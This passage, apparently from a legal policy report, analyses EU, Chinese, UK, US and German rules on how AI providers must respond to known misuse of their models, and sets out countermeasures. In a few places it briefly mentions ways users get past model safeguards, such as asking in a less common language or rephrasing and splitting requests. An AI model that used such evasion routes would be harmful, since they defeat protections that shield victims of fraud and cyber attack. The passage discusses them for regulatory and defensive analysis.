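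The other gap concerns people who run the model at home. The Act bars deployers from using a system to make the forbidden material, but its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour on a home computer has therefore probably not breached Article 5, though they may well have committed a crime under national law.

There is also some uncertainty about whether this ban covers systems released before it applied. The Regulation gave older systems no separate grace period, but the AI Act defines "placing on the market" as first supply. A company that published its weights in 2024 might argue that it had placed its system on the market before the ban applied. That argument is weaker if the company still offers the download.

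In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) urge the EU to ensure that the ban covers the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Only eight had manipulated images live on a site. Twenty-two appeared on "gateway" pages, which link to a nudification tool beside a member's biography or portrait. The figure of 50 therefore measures exposure to the trade in these images more than the number of members with fake images online. The gateway pages also show a limit of any duty to correct, because the people who run them want the tools used this way. A regulator has to shut the tools down or cut off the traffic to them.

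### Guidance, enforcement and fines

Providers do not yet have final guidance on any of this. The European Commission announced draft guidelines in a press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, and invited comments until 8 January 2027. They will supplement its existing guidelines on prohibited practices. The Commission notes that those existing guidelines are non-binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

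National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office has sole authority, with some exceptions, when the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. It also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform. If the photo-editing company built its own general-purpose model, it would answer to the AI Office. A start-up that built an app on someone else's model, using downloaded weights, would usually answer to a national authority. An authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has four months to say what it intends to do or why it won't act.

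The AI Office's powers over these systems partly fill the oversight gap that Article 4c left. The Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to give access to its system. It can also order a company to keep data, including requests and flags that may otherwise be deleted under ordinary rules before anyone examines them. If the company offers commitments, such as a new filter by a certain date, the Office can make them binding. A company that ignores a final decision may face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

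The maximum fine for breaching the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €700 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. The smaller fine may not deter someone running a profitable nudification app, so an order to withdraw the app probably matters more.

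European authorities will struggle to find the developers of many such apps, especially anonymous ones outside Europe. The Commission can reach app stores, search engines and social networks far more easily. On the day the ban began to apply, it also sent information requests under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they prevent these apps from spreading.

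### Broader duties for models with systemic risk

Article 5 has no equivalent entry for fraud or malware. For those, the EU's main provision for model providers is Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model above the 10^25 computing threshold has systemic risk.

Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The assessment must cover risks from the model's use as well as its development, so the provider must mitigate any systemic risk that misuse creates. But the article does not specify a mitigation measure or a deadline, and it does not mention trends.

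The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk also leaves out much ordinary crime. The Act defines it as a risk specific to the most capable models, with a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. An increase from 1,000 to 2,000 accounts using a service for fraud would probably not qualify, even if the provider was certain of it. Evidence that a model gives working help with a biological weapon could qualify even if it came from a single account.

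The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. Several of the Code's measures concern what happens after release.

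Measure 3.5 requires monitoring once the model is on the market. Its suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, privacy-preserving analysis of requests and answers, and records of breaches of the provider's use restrictions. It also suggests watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use, which a provider can do even when it cannot see users' requests.

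Suppose this monitoring shows that users have found a way round a model's safeguards against cyber attacks. Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update its Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why the release is justified, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. If the risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to take appropriate steps to return it to an acceptable level, which may include strengthening safeguards, restricting the model's availability, or withdrawing or recalling the model. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that can withstand deliberate attack and suit the way the provider has released the model.

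Together these measures are the closest thing in EU law to a general procedure for responding to a misuse trend. Their weakness is that each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk under Measure 4.1. Two companies could reach different conclusions about the same rise in cyber misuse while each correctly followed its own framework. The AI Office can challenge a framework that is too lenient, but it would first have to show why it is too lenient.

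Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other adequate means that it does. Signing does not prove compliance, since the 2026 Regulation notes that codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity.

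### What the open-source exemptions cover

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from only some of its obligations. Article 53 excuses them from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 54 excuses those outside the EU from appointing a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

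A model counts as open-source under the EU AI Act only if its provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, so not every open-weight model qualifies.

These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, which are subject to Article 55 in full. They make little difference to the duty to correct misuse, because the Act's rules for models impose no such duty on providers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold, whether or not they publish the weights. Those providers have the duty only if they also supply a system within the scope of Article 5 or another provision on systems.

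### What the Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, which Holistic AI's *Article 93* reproduces, it may request three kinds of measures where necessary and appropriate:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties of model providers;
- mitigation, where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
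- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with a request. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, less than half the maximum it would face under the ban on sexual deepfakes.

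The item on compliance does not mention Article 55, so if a provider has failed to mitigate misuse of a model with systemic risk, the Commission's clearest way to demand mitigation is to evaluate the model first and establish a serious concern. Under Article 92, it may evaluate the model through an API or with access to the source code. Requiring an evaluation first protects providers from orders based on a few alarming headlines, but it takes time, and a two-week misuse campaign could be over before the evaluation begins. The AI Office may also open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting any measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers mitigation measures during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

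The item on restriction, withdrawal and recall is not expressly limited to models with systemic risk, so its text would allow the Commission to use it against a smaller model where necessary and appropriate. A provider would dispute such an order in court. For an open-weight model, the order could do little more than stop further downloads.

The AI Office began by sending information requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* puts the number of providers at more than 30. The requests covered security and copyright, not misuse by customers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* notes that a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law. The requests still give the Office practice in obtaining internal records, which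 it would need to pursue a case about known misuse.

### China's general duty to correct and report

China adopted a much broader duty three years earlier. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 14 treats unlawful content and unlawful use separately.

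A provider that discovers unlawful content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and remove it. It must also correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report to the authorities. A provider that discovers a user using the service for illegal activity must warn the user, restrict the service's functions, or suspend or end the service to that user, in line with the law and the user agreement. It must also keep records of the case and report it to the authorities.

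Article 14 requires a provider to act against even a single fraudster it discovers. It does not require a trend, a minimum number of cases or a particularly capable model. The article is harder to apply when the provider has only aggregate knowledge. If a provider can tell that fraud has doubled but not which flagged users are responsible, it has not yet discovered a user it could suspend. It could still retrain the model if it has found unlawful content, but a polite and accurate email in a bank's style may not be unlawful until somebody uses it to deceive.

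An earlier draft, from April 2023, would have given providers three months to retrain a model so that it did not produce the same unlawful content again. The final version dropped that deadline, leaving "promptly" as the only measure of speed. The change was sensible because some failures take a day to fix and others return after every attempt.

Article 14 does not mention proportionality, and it covers a very wide range of content. Article 4 of the same Measures prohibits content that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image, as well as violence, obscenity and false information. The duty to remove and report unlawful content therefore also serves political censorship. Another country could copy the sequence of stopping, correcting, recording and reporting without banning the same content.

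The Measures apply to whoever provides the service, including through an API. A company that only publishes weights is probably outside Article 14 unless it also runs the model for the public. A company that downloads the weights and offers them as a chatbot has the full duty. Penalties come mainly from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data protection. If none of these laws applies, the authorities may issue a warning or order a correction, and they may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised that law's maximum fine to 10 million yuan but did not change Article 14.

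### Removal duties in the UK and the US

British and American law mostly requires companies to take down images, and leaves the model that made them alone.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and user-to-user services, on which users can encounter one another's content. Providers of user-to-user services must have proportionate systems for swiftly taking down illegal content once they learn of it, whether from a complaint or in any other way. Ofcom, the regulator, can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act covers AI-generated images that users share on the service in the same way as any other images.

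Chatbots fit this scheme badly. A chatbot within a social network is part of a regulated service, but one that talks to each user alone and does not search the web may fall outside the duties on illegal content, because no user encounters what another user has made. Under the Act's 2023 wording, the provider of such a chatbot could have many reports that the chatbot was helping fraudsters and still have no duty to correct it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

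The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence suits open-weight models better than a duty to correct does, because it applies to the person who modifies and distributes the model. It does not require the original provider to act after learning of the modification.

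Shultz and colleagues report that new rules in the UK and the US require the removal of AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. The US rule is in the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025 and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. When a depicted person sends a valid request, the platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

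The Take It Down Act mainly covers services that provide a forum for content from their users. An image generator with a public gallery may qualify, but one that delivers each picture privately probably does not. Even where the Act applies, the platform only has to remove a particular image and its copies, not change the model that produced them. The generator could therefore keep making new images of the same person even if the platform met every removal deadline.

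No federal statute imposes a general duty on model providers to correct misuse they know about, though bills pending in Congress would add duties. Federal law does require online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but not to search for it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework promises to strengthen safeguards after serious misuse, the state can enforce that promise. The Act covers only catastrophic risks, so a large rise in ordinary fraud would not trigger it.

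### The duties side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Required measure | Open-weight treatment | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1a), for general image systems | Observed or reported generation of the forbidden images or abuse material | Reasonable and adequate correction, alongside safeguards that prevent the output | Covered if released as a system; correction must be reasonable for the way the provider released it | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher; the lower for small and medium-sized companies |
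| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | A systemic risk, including one from misuse | Assess and mitigate; signatories also monitor after release and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary | No exemption for models with systemic risk | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A request from the Commission; for mitigation, a serious concern after an evaluation | Comply, mitigate, restrict, withdraw or recall | Provider can stop distribution but cannot recover copies | Same as for Article 55 |
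| China, Interim Measures, Article 14 | Discovery of unlawful content or an unlawful user | Stop and remove content, correct the model, restrict or suspend the user, keep records, report | Falls on whoever runs the model as a public service | Fines under other laws; orders to correct; suspension of the service |
| UK, Online Safety Act 2023 | Knowledge of illegal content on a regulated service | Proportionate systems for swift removal | No duty arises from publishing weights alone | Up to £18 million or 10% of revenue, whichever is higher |
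| US, Take It Down Act | Valid request from a depicted person | Remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove copies | No duty arises from publishing weights alone | Civil penalties in FTC enforcement |

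## Whether knowing the rate of misuse makes a provider liable

Someone harmed by a user of an AI model can sue the provider even where no statute required the provider to act. The court must then decide how much it matters that the provider was nearly certain misuse was occurring but had only weak evidence about any one user. In the earlier example, the provider could be sure that misuse had doubled, yet about 85% of the accounts it flagged belonged to lawful users. In the United States, such knowledge rarely makes a company liable as an accomplice, but it matters much more to a claim that the company was negligent.

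### Statistical and individualised knowledge

In "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons distinguishes individualised knowledge from statistical knowledge. People have individualised knowledge when they are aware that their act will harm a particular victim, and statistical knowledge when they are aware that their activity will very probably harm someone, without knowing whom. Simons discusses the owner of a large construction project who correctly predicts that a few workers will die despite reasonable precautions. The owner can go ahead without being a murderer, or even negligent. But if the same owner killed one worker by knowingly driving a truck into them, that could be murder.

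The builder may be surer of a death than the driver, so certainty does not explain the difference. Scale explains more of it. Suppose a day's work on a well-run site carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. A project of five million working days would have five deaths on average, and the chance of at least one is above 99%. If a hundred small firms split the same work equally, each would have only about a 5% chance of a death. A rule that treated near-certainty as intent would find that the large builder intended to kill but the small firms did not, although all of them took equal care. It would treat a provider with ten million users and one with ten thousand just as unevenly.

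American tort law generally treats a person as intending harm if they know it is substantially certain. But the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, suggests limiting this rule to cases where the person knows the harm will fall on a particular victim, or on someone in a small group in one place.

A builder cannot find out in advance which worker will fall, but a hosted AI provider can often turn statistical knowledge into individualised knowledge by investigating. At ten minutes per account, fifty reviewers could check all the flagged accounts in the example in about a week. A provider that had the resources to do this and chose not to has a weaker claim to the leniency shown to the builder. An open-weight provider has no accounts to check, so it is closer to the builder's position.

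### Helping someone else's wrong

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack in which an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a US law that covers anyone who aids an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little about it.

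The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, even assuming that the companies knew this. Aiding and abetting required conscious, culpable participation in the wrong, but the companies had treated Islamic State like any other user, and nothing tied their services closely to this attack. The Court found no duty to cut off customers after discovering illicit use, and added that such a duty would not necessarily turn distant inaction into assistance. Violating a statute that required providers to correct misuse would therefore not by itself make a provider an accomplice. The Court left room for liability in other cases, such as when a company provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to terrorists would itself be culpable.

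*Smith and Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) concerned a longer supply chain. Mexico alleged that American gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew regularly sold to traffickers for the drug cartels. A 2005 statute blocks most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns, with an exception for makers that knowingly broke a law on gun sales or helped someone else break one. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico's complaint did not fit the exception. Mexico had not identified particular unlawful sales that the makers had assisted, and the makers mostly sold to wholesalers rather than to the dealers. The Court considered their failure to impose stricter controls to be indifference at most.

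A provider that sells access to app builders is in a similar position if it knows that some of the builders' customers are fraudsters but not which ones. Its position would be worse if it sought more business from a customer it knew to be crooked. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had sold one small-town doctor far more morphine than a lawful practice could use and encouraged large orders with discounts.

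Cox, the internet service provider sued in *Cox v. Sony* (2026), knew more than the platforms or the gun makers did. It had received more than 163,000 notices of music piracy, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). The notices pointed to particular subscribers' connections. Sony and other music companies argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online to preserve its revenue while cutting off customers who did not pay. A jury awarded them $1 billion.

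An appeals court overturned part of that verdict and ordered that damages be reassessed. The Supreme Court then reversed the remaining finding, that Cox had contributed to its subscribers' infringement. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* explains that Cox had neither encouraged infringement nor offered a service designed mainly for it, and that internet access has substantial lawful uses. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the opinion, which says a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". The copyright owner must show that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

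All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, did not join the majority's reasoning. Her concurrence would leave other forms of secondary liability available (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026). Under the majority's rule, at least for copyright, even knowing that specific users infringe does not make a provider liable without intent.

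None of the three decisions concerned negligence. Two depended on particular statutes, one on terrorism and one on guns, and the third concerned copyright. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* identifies potential implications for generative AI services, but the comparison with an internet provider is imperfect. Cox carried files that other people had made, whereas a language model composes the phishing email itself, which a court might regard as more active help. In a copyright case, a court might also ask whether the AI company had infringed directly, which *Cox* did not decide. A provider that advertised its model as good at writing scams would have trouble arguing that it had not induced misuse or tailored the model to it.

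### Negligence and defective products

A provider can be liable for negligence if it owed a duty of reasonable care, broke it and thereby caused the harm, even if it neither wanted the misuse nor joined in it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that American law recognises a general duty to take reasonable care against causing physical harm, including by enabling a criminal. If conduct was careless because it risked a crime, that crime does not excuse it. Florida's Supreme Court, for instance, held that an organisation possessing anthrax owed a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

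A measured trend can be strong evidence in such a case. Suppose a provider's weekly review shows that users have begun to obtain working ransomware by asking in a less common language. Extending an existing filter to that language would take three days. The provider waits four months, and attackers use the model to shut down a hospital's computers during a patient's surgery. The patient's family does not have to show that the provider knew who the attackers were. The review shows when the provider learned of the problem, how long it did nothing, and that it could foresee this kind of harm.

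The same record could help a provider that acted sensibly. It might show that a stricter filter would have stopped ten more attackers but locked out thousands of security engineers who were fixing the same weaknesses. Negligence law weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, and locking out those engineers can count as part of the burden.

Courts may still stop a case before it reaches a jury. They have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether customers have valid licences, although some buyers will drive badly. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing it. He also rejects the view that developers should never be liable for misuse. He leaves the exact boundary open, but says that a developer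 should not be categorically immune where readily available monitoring would have caught strong signs of a user's distress.

Liability also depends on the type of harm. Negligence law mainly protects people against physical injury and property damage, and courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss. Strong evidence of a rise in fraud may therefore help victims in court less than weaker evidence of a rise in attacks on hospitals. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty where a model itself behaves much like a human wrongdoer, but that would not obviously help someone who lost their savings to a swindler using the model as a writing tool.

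A plaintiff must also show that the carelessness caused the injury. If the attacker could have used another model, or had already written most of the malware, better monitoring might not have prevented the injury. American courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. When a provider hosts the model, its logs may supply direct proof. The victim of an attack that used a downloaded model may be unable to show which model it was.

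In product liability cases, which concern harm from defective products, courts often ask a similar question about whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida held that a chatbot could count as a product. Courts disagree about software in general, and a California state court reached the opposite conclusion about social media platforms. A company that publishes weights to promote its paid services might be a commercial distributor and therefore subject to product liability. A university research group that publishes weights with no commercial motive almost certainly would not be subject to it, though the group could still be negligent.

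Neither kind of claim gives enough protection against the largest harms. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. A $10 million safety programme would reduce the risk from 2% to 1%, a $50 million programme to 0.5%, and a $200 million programme to 0.1%. Choosing the middle programme over the cheapest costs an extra $40 million and prevents a further $1 billion in expected damage. But the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability, where it pays regardless of fault, the extra spending would save it only $25 million in expected losses, so it would rationally choose the cheapest programme.

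Negligence improves on this if a court would accept the middle programme as reasonable care, because a developer that adopts it then escapes all liability. Even so, the $200 million programme would not be worth its cost to the developer, because staying with the cheapest programme carries an expected loss of at most $50 million.

### Warnings and withdrawal after release

A provider may learn of misuse only after releasing a model. Many American states recognise a duty to warn after sale, and the product liability volume of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets out four conditions for it:

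1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

These conditions suit a toaster that catches fire better than a model used for fraud. A warning can help the toaster's owner avoid a fire, but a person committing fraud already knows about it, so a useful warning has to go to someone else. For example, a hosted provider could tell app builders that criminals are using a certain kind of customer-service bot to collect passwords, and the builders could then change their bots. The general public is harder to warn, because a message that any email might be a scam gives people little to act on.

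A hosted provider also keeps supplying the model, so a court need not treat its conduct as a finished sale. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court described a manufacturer's duty as a continuum, from a warning, through a stronger warning, to withdrawing a product that the company knows or should know is too dangerous for anyone to use. A general-purpose model with millions of lawful users will rarely be dangerous enough to require withdrawal, but a single feature might be, such as a voice-cloning tool that people use almost entirely to impersonate other people's relatives.

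An open-weight provider can put a warning on the download page, and third-party hosts may be able to contact registered users. These warnings could help a hospital that has built the model into its software learn of a security flaw, but they will not stop a criminal with a private copy. The *Restatement* does not generally require a seller to recall a product unless the government orders a recall or the seller begins one voluntarily, so an American court would be unlikely to find a provider liable merely for failing to recover its weights.

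### Specific knowledge in German law

German law offers a different model, built around notices. In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, Feng proposes applying to AI the rules German courts developed for websites that host other people's content. The proposal covers copyright and personality rights, which protect a person's reputation and image, but not fraud or malware. Feng argues that the provider does not itself commit the infringement when its system generates a false statement about someone, but that it can be liable for failing to prevent the next one if it had the means to control the danger and broke its duty of care.

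That duty depends largely on knowledge of a specific infringement. In a 2013 case about a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the company had to prevent further violations once an affected person had notified it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021, in cases about YouTube and the file-hosting service Uploaded, that general awareness that users are infringing rights is not enough. Feng would extend that view to generative AI. A provider that knew that 3% of its images infringed copyright would not, on that basis alone, have to find them all.

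Feng makes exceptions for infringement that is obvious from the facts, which a provider cannot ignore, and for applications with a heightened risk, which may need active monitoring even without a notice. A Chinese court took this approach when it held that a platform where users could train and share small add-on models owed a higher standard of care. One add-on made the platform reliably produce images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and other users could reuse it as often as they liked. A measured rate of misuse could also be evidence that an application has a heightened risk.

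Under Feng's proposal, upstream providers that sell model access to businesses or release open-source models would not have to act on specific infringements, even when the injured person notifies them. Feng reasons that the businesses control how people use the model. The exemption works when one customer's app causes the trouble and that customer can fix it, but it works badly for abuse spread across many apps, which only the upstream provider can see.

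Not all German courts have accepted that liability depends on knowledge. A regional court in Kiel held a company liable for false information that its portal had compiled automatically, and did not require that the company be notified first. Feng, writing while the decision was under appeal, criticises it because it could force providers to check every output.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

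The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

A claimant doesn't have to prove that the provider knew about misuse, but could use misuse figures to help show what was foreseeable. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, and a recital extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the behaviour of children. It is unclear whether this covers deliberate crime. If the product is defective, a third party's contribution to the damage, such as exploiting a security flaw, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

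Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the product went on the market. The largest change for hosted models is that the new Directive removes this defence where the product remains within the manufacturer's control and the defect comes from software or from a lack of updates needed for safety. Suppose users find a way around a safeguard six months after launch, and the hosted provider leaves the gap open. The provider could not defend itself merely by showing that the safeguard worked at launch.

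A manufacturer's control over downloaded software includes the ability to supply updates. But under a recital, the manufacturer should not be liable if the owner fails to install a safety update. An open-weight provider that publishes a repaired version therefore has a reasonable defense to a claim about an old copy, while one that could easily have published a repair and did not is more exposed to liability.

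The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supply is commercial if the provider charges a price, and it can be if the provider collects personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. A company that builds free software into a product it sells is liable for defects the software causes, even if the volunteers who wrote it are not. The difficult case is a company that gives model weights away to attract customers for its paid services.

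Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they did not use professionally. A hospital could not claim for the cost of a ransomware attack, though a patient injured as a result might. Someone who lost only money to a scam could not claim. Feng points out that the Directive also does not cover infringements of copyright and personality rights.

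### The incentive not to look

If records of misuse can become evidence, a provider may prefer not to create them. Ramakrishnan describes the same problem in litigation over toxic substances. A company that investigates its product may produce proof that the product causes harm and that the company knew, which can expose it to punitive damages. Liability may even favour releasing a model for download, which is riskier, because a hosted service, unlike a downloaded model, generates logs that help victims.

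The objection applies only weakly to the rules on aiding and abetting, because knowledge alone seldom creates liability under them. It is more serious for negligence, and for a German-style duty that begins when a provider learns of a specific infringement. Replacing negligence with strict liability would not remove the problem, since companies would still have reason to avoid producing evidence of causation.

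One way to discourage providers from avoiding knowledge of misuse is to require them to monitor for it, as the EU's Code of Practice does for models with systemic risk. A provider that never looked for misuse has then already broken a rule. But a provider can still monitor badly on purpose, by using a classifier that detects little of the misuse.

Courts can also treat a company as knowing what it reasonably should have known, which is called constructive knowledge. The American duty to warn after sale works this way. So does part of the new Directive, which excuses a manufacturer for failing to discover a defect only if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it. A plaintiff still has to show what a proper search would have found, and reports by other companies can help. For example, if three providers have described the same method of extracting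 malware, a fourth will struggle to justify never testing for it.

Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge, but the test is strict. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A provider that switched off its fraud classifier after alarming results in the first week could meet that test, but one that had merely never built a classifier probably would not.

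The remaining reply is to protect companies that investigate. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online intermediaries do not lose their liability exemptions merely because they look for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. Feng wants similar treatment for AI providers, so that a court would not presume knowledge just because a provider ran a filter. The protection should not extend to a provider that finds specific illegal content and leaves it in place. American federal courts generally do not allow repairs made after an injury to be used to prove negligence, which protects the provider's fix, but they often admit the investigation that led to it.

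No one knows how strongly fear of liability discourages monitoring at AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misuse despite the risk of liability, so other motives clearly matter, but both companies choose what to publish. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change in liability rules would be enough and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate before harm occurs.

### The state suits against OpenAI

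Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The suits are at an early stage. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

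The suits mostly concern ChatGPT's effects on its own users rather than criminals' use of it against others, but they could still show how courts treat aggregate knowledge. If a company describes its product as safe, its internal figures on harmful conversations are directly relevant to whether that description was misleading, even if the company could not identify any user at risk.

OpenAI also faces private claims. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company had rushed the model to market. OpenAI replied that it took reasonable steps and tested its models thoroughly before and after release. In the cases of this kind that Ramakrishnan found, each developer argued that it had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's dangerous behaviour had been impossible to predict or prevent. A defence of reasonable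 precautions depends on records of what the developer knew and did.

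## How a provider that hosts its model can respond

The table lists the measures a provider that hosts its model can take, from those that affect one user to those that affect everyone. The speeds are rough estimates for a provider that already has the tools and staff.

| Measure | What it stops | How fast | Whom it burdens | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Careless users who did not know the rule | Seconds | The user who receives it | Deliberate misusers ignore it and learn that the provider has noticed them |
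| Rate limit (a cap on requests) | Bulk misuse, such as spam | Minutes | Heavy lawful users | Misusers spread their requests over more accounts; one answer may be all they need |
| Account ban | Further use of that account | Minutes, after a review that may take days | Lawful users banned by mistake | Misusers open a new account or go to another company |
| Ban of linked accounts | Groups with spare accounts | Days | People who share a network, card or employer with a misuser | Groups keep their accounts separate |
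| Identity checks | Cheap replacement accounts | Weeks to introduce | Every user, especially those without accepted documents | Misusers borrow, buy or steal a verified account |
| Restricted access to a capability | Use by people the provider has not vetted | Days to weeks | Specialists waiting for approval | Someone steals or shares a vetted account |
| New refusals or filters | A known kind of request, whoever sends it | Hours for a filter, weeks for retraining | Lawful users with similar requests | Misusers rephrase the request or split it up |
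| Removal of a feature | Everything that depends on the feature | Hours | All its users | The same ability remains available elsewhere in the service |
| Withdrawal of the model | All use of that model on the provider's service | Hours | All users, and every app built on the model | Misusers move to another model |

A provider should generally move down the table as misuse becomes more serious. A ban works only on accounts the provider has found, while a filter also stops people the provider has not found. Missing one in seven offenders does little harm if they are spammers, but could be catastrophic if they are seeking help with a biological weapon.

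When a provider is deciding whether to withdraw a model or feature, the scale of misuse matters mainly as a share of total use. The 2,000 misusers in the earlier example held 0.02% of the service's 10 million accounts, so withdrawing the model would cut off about 5,000 lawful users for each misuser. But if 60% of the people using a voice-cloning feature were impersonating someone, removing the feature would affect only two lawful users for every three misusers.

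A provider does not have to try the measures in this order. Engineers can switch off a feature in an hour, but tracing the people who abused it may take a week. When the harm is serious, it makes sense to switch the feature off first and restore it once a narrower measure is ready.

### Reviewing the 11,798 flagged accounts

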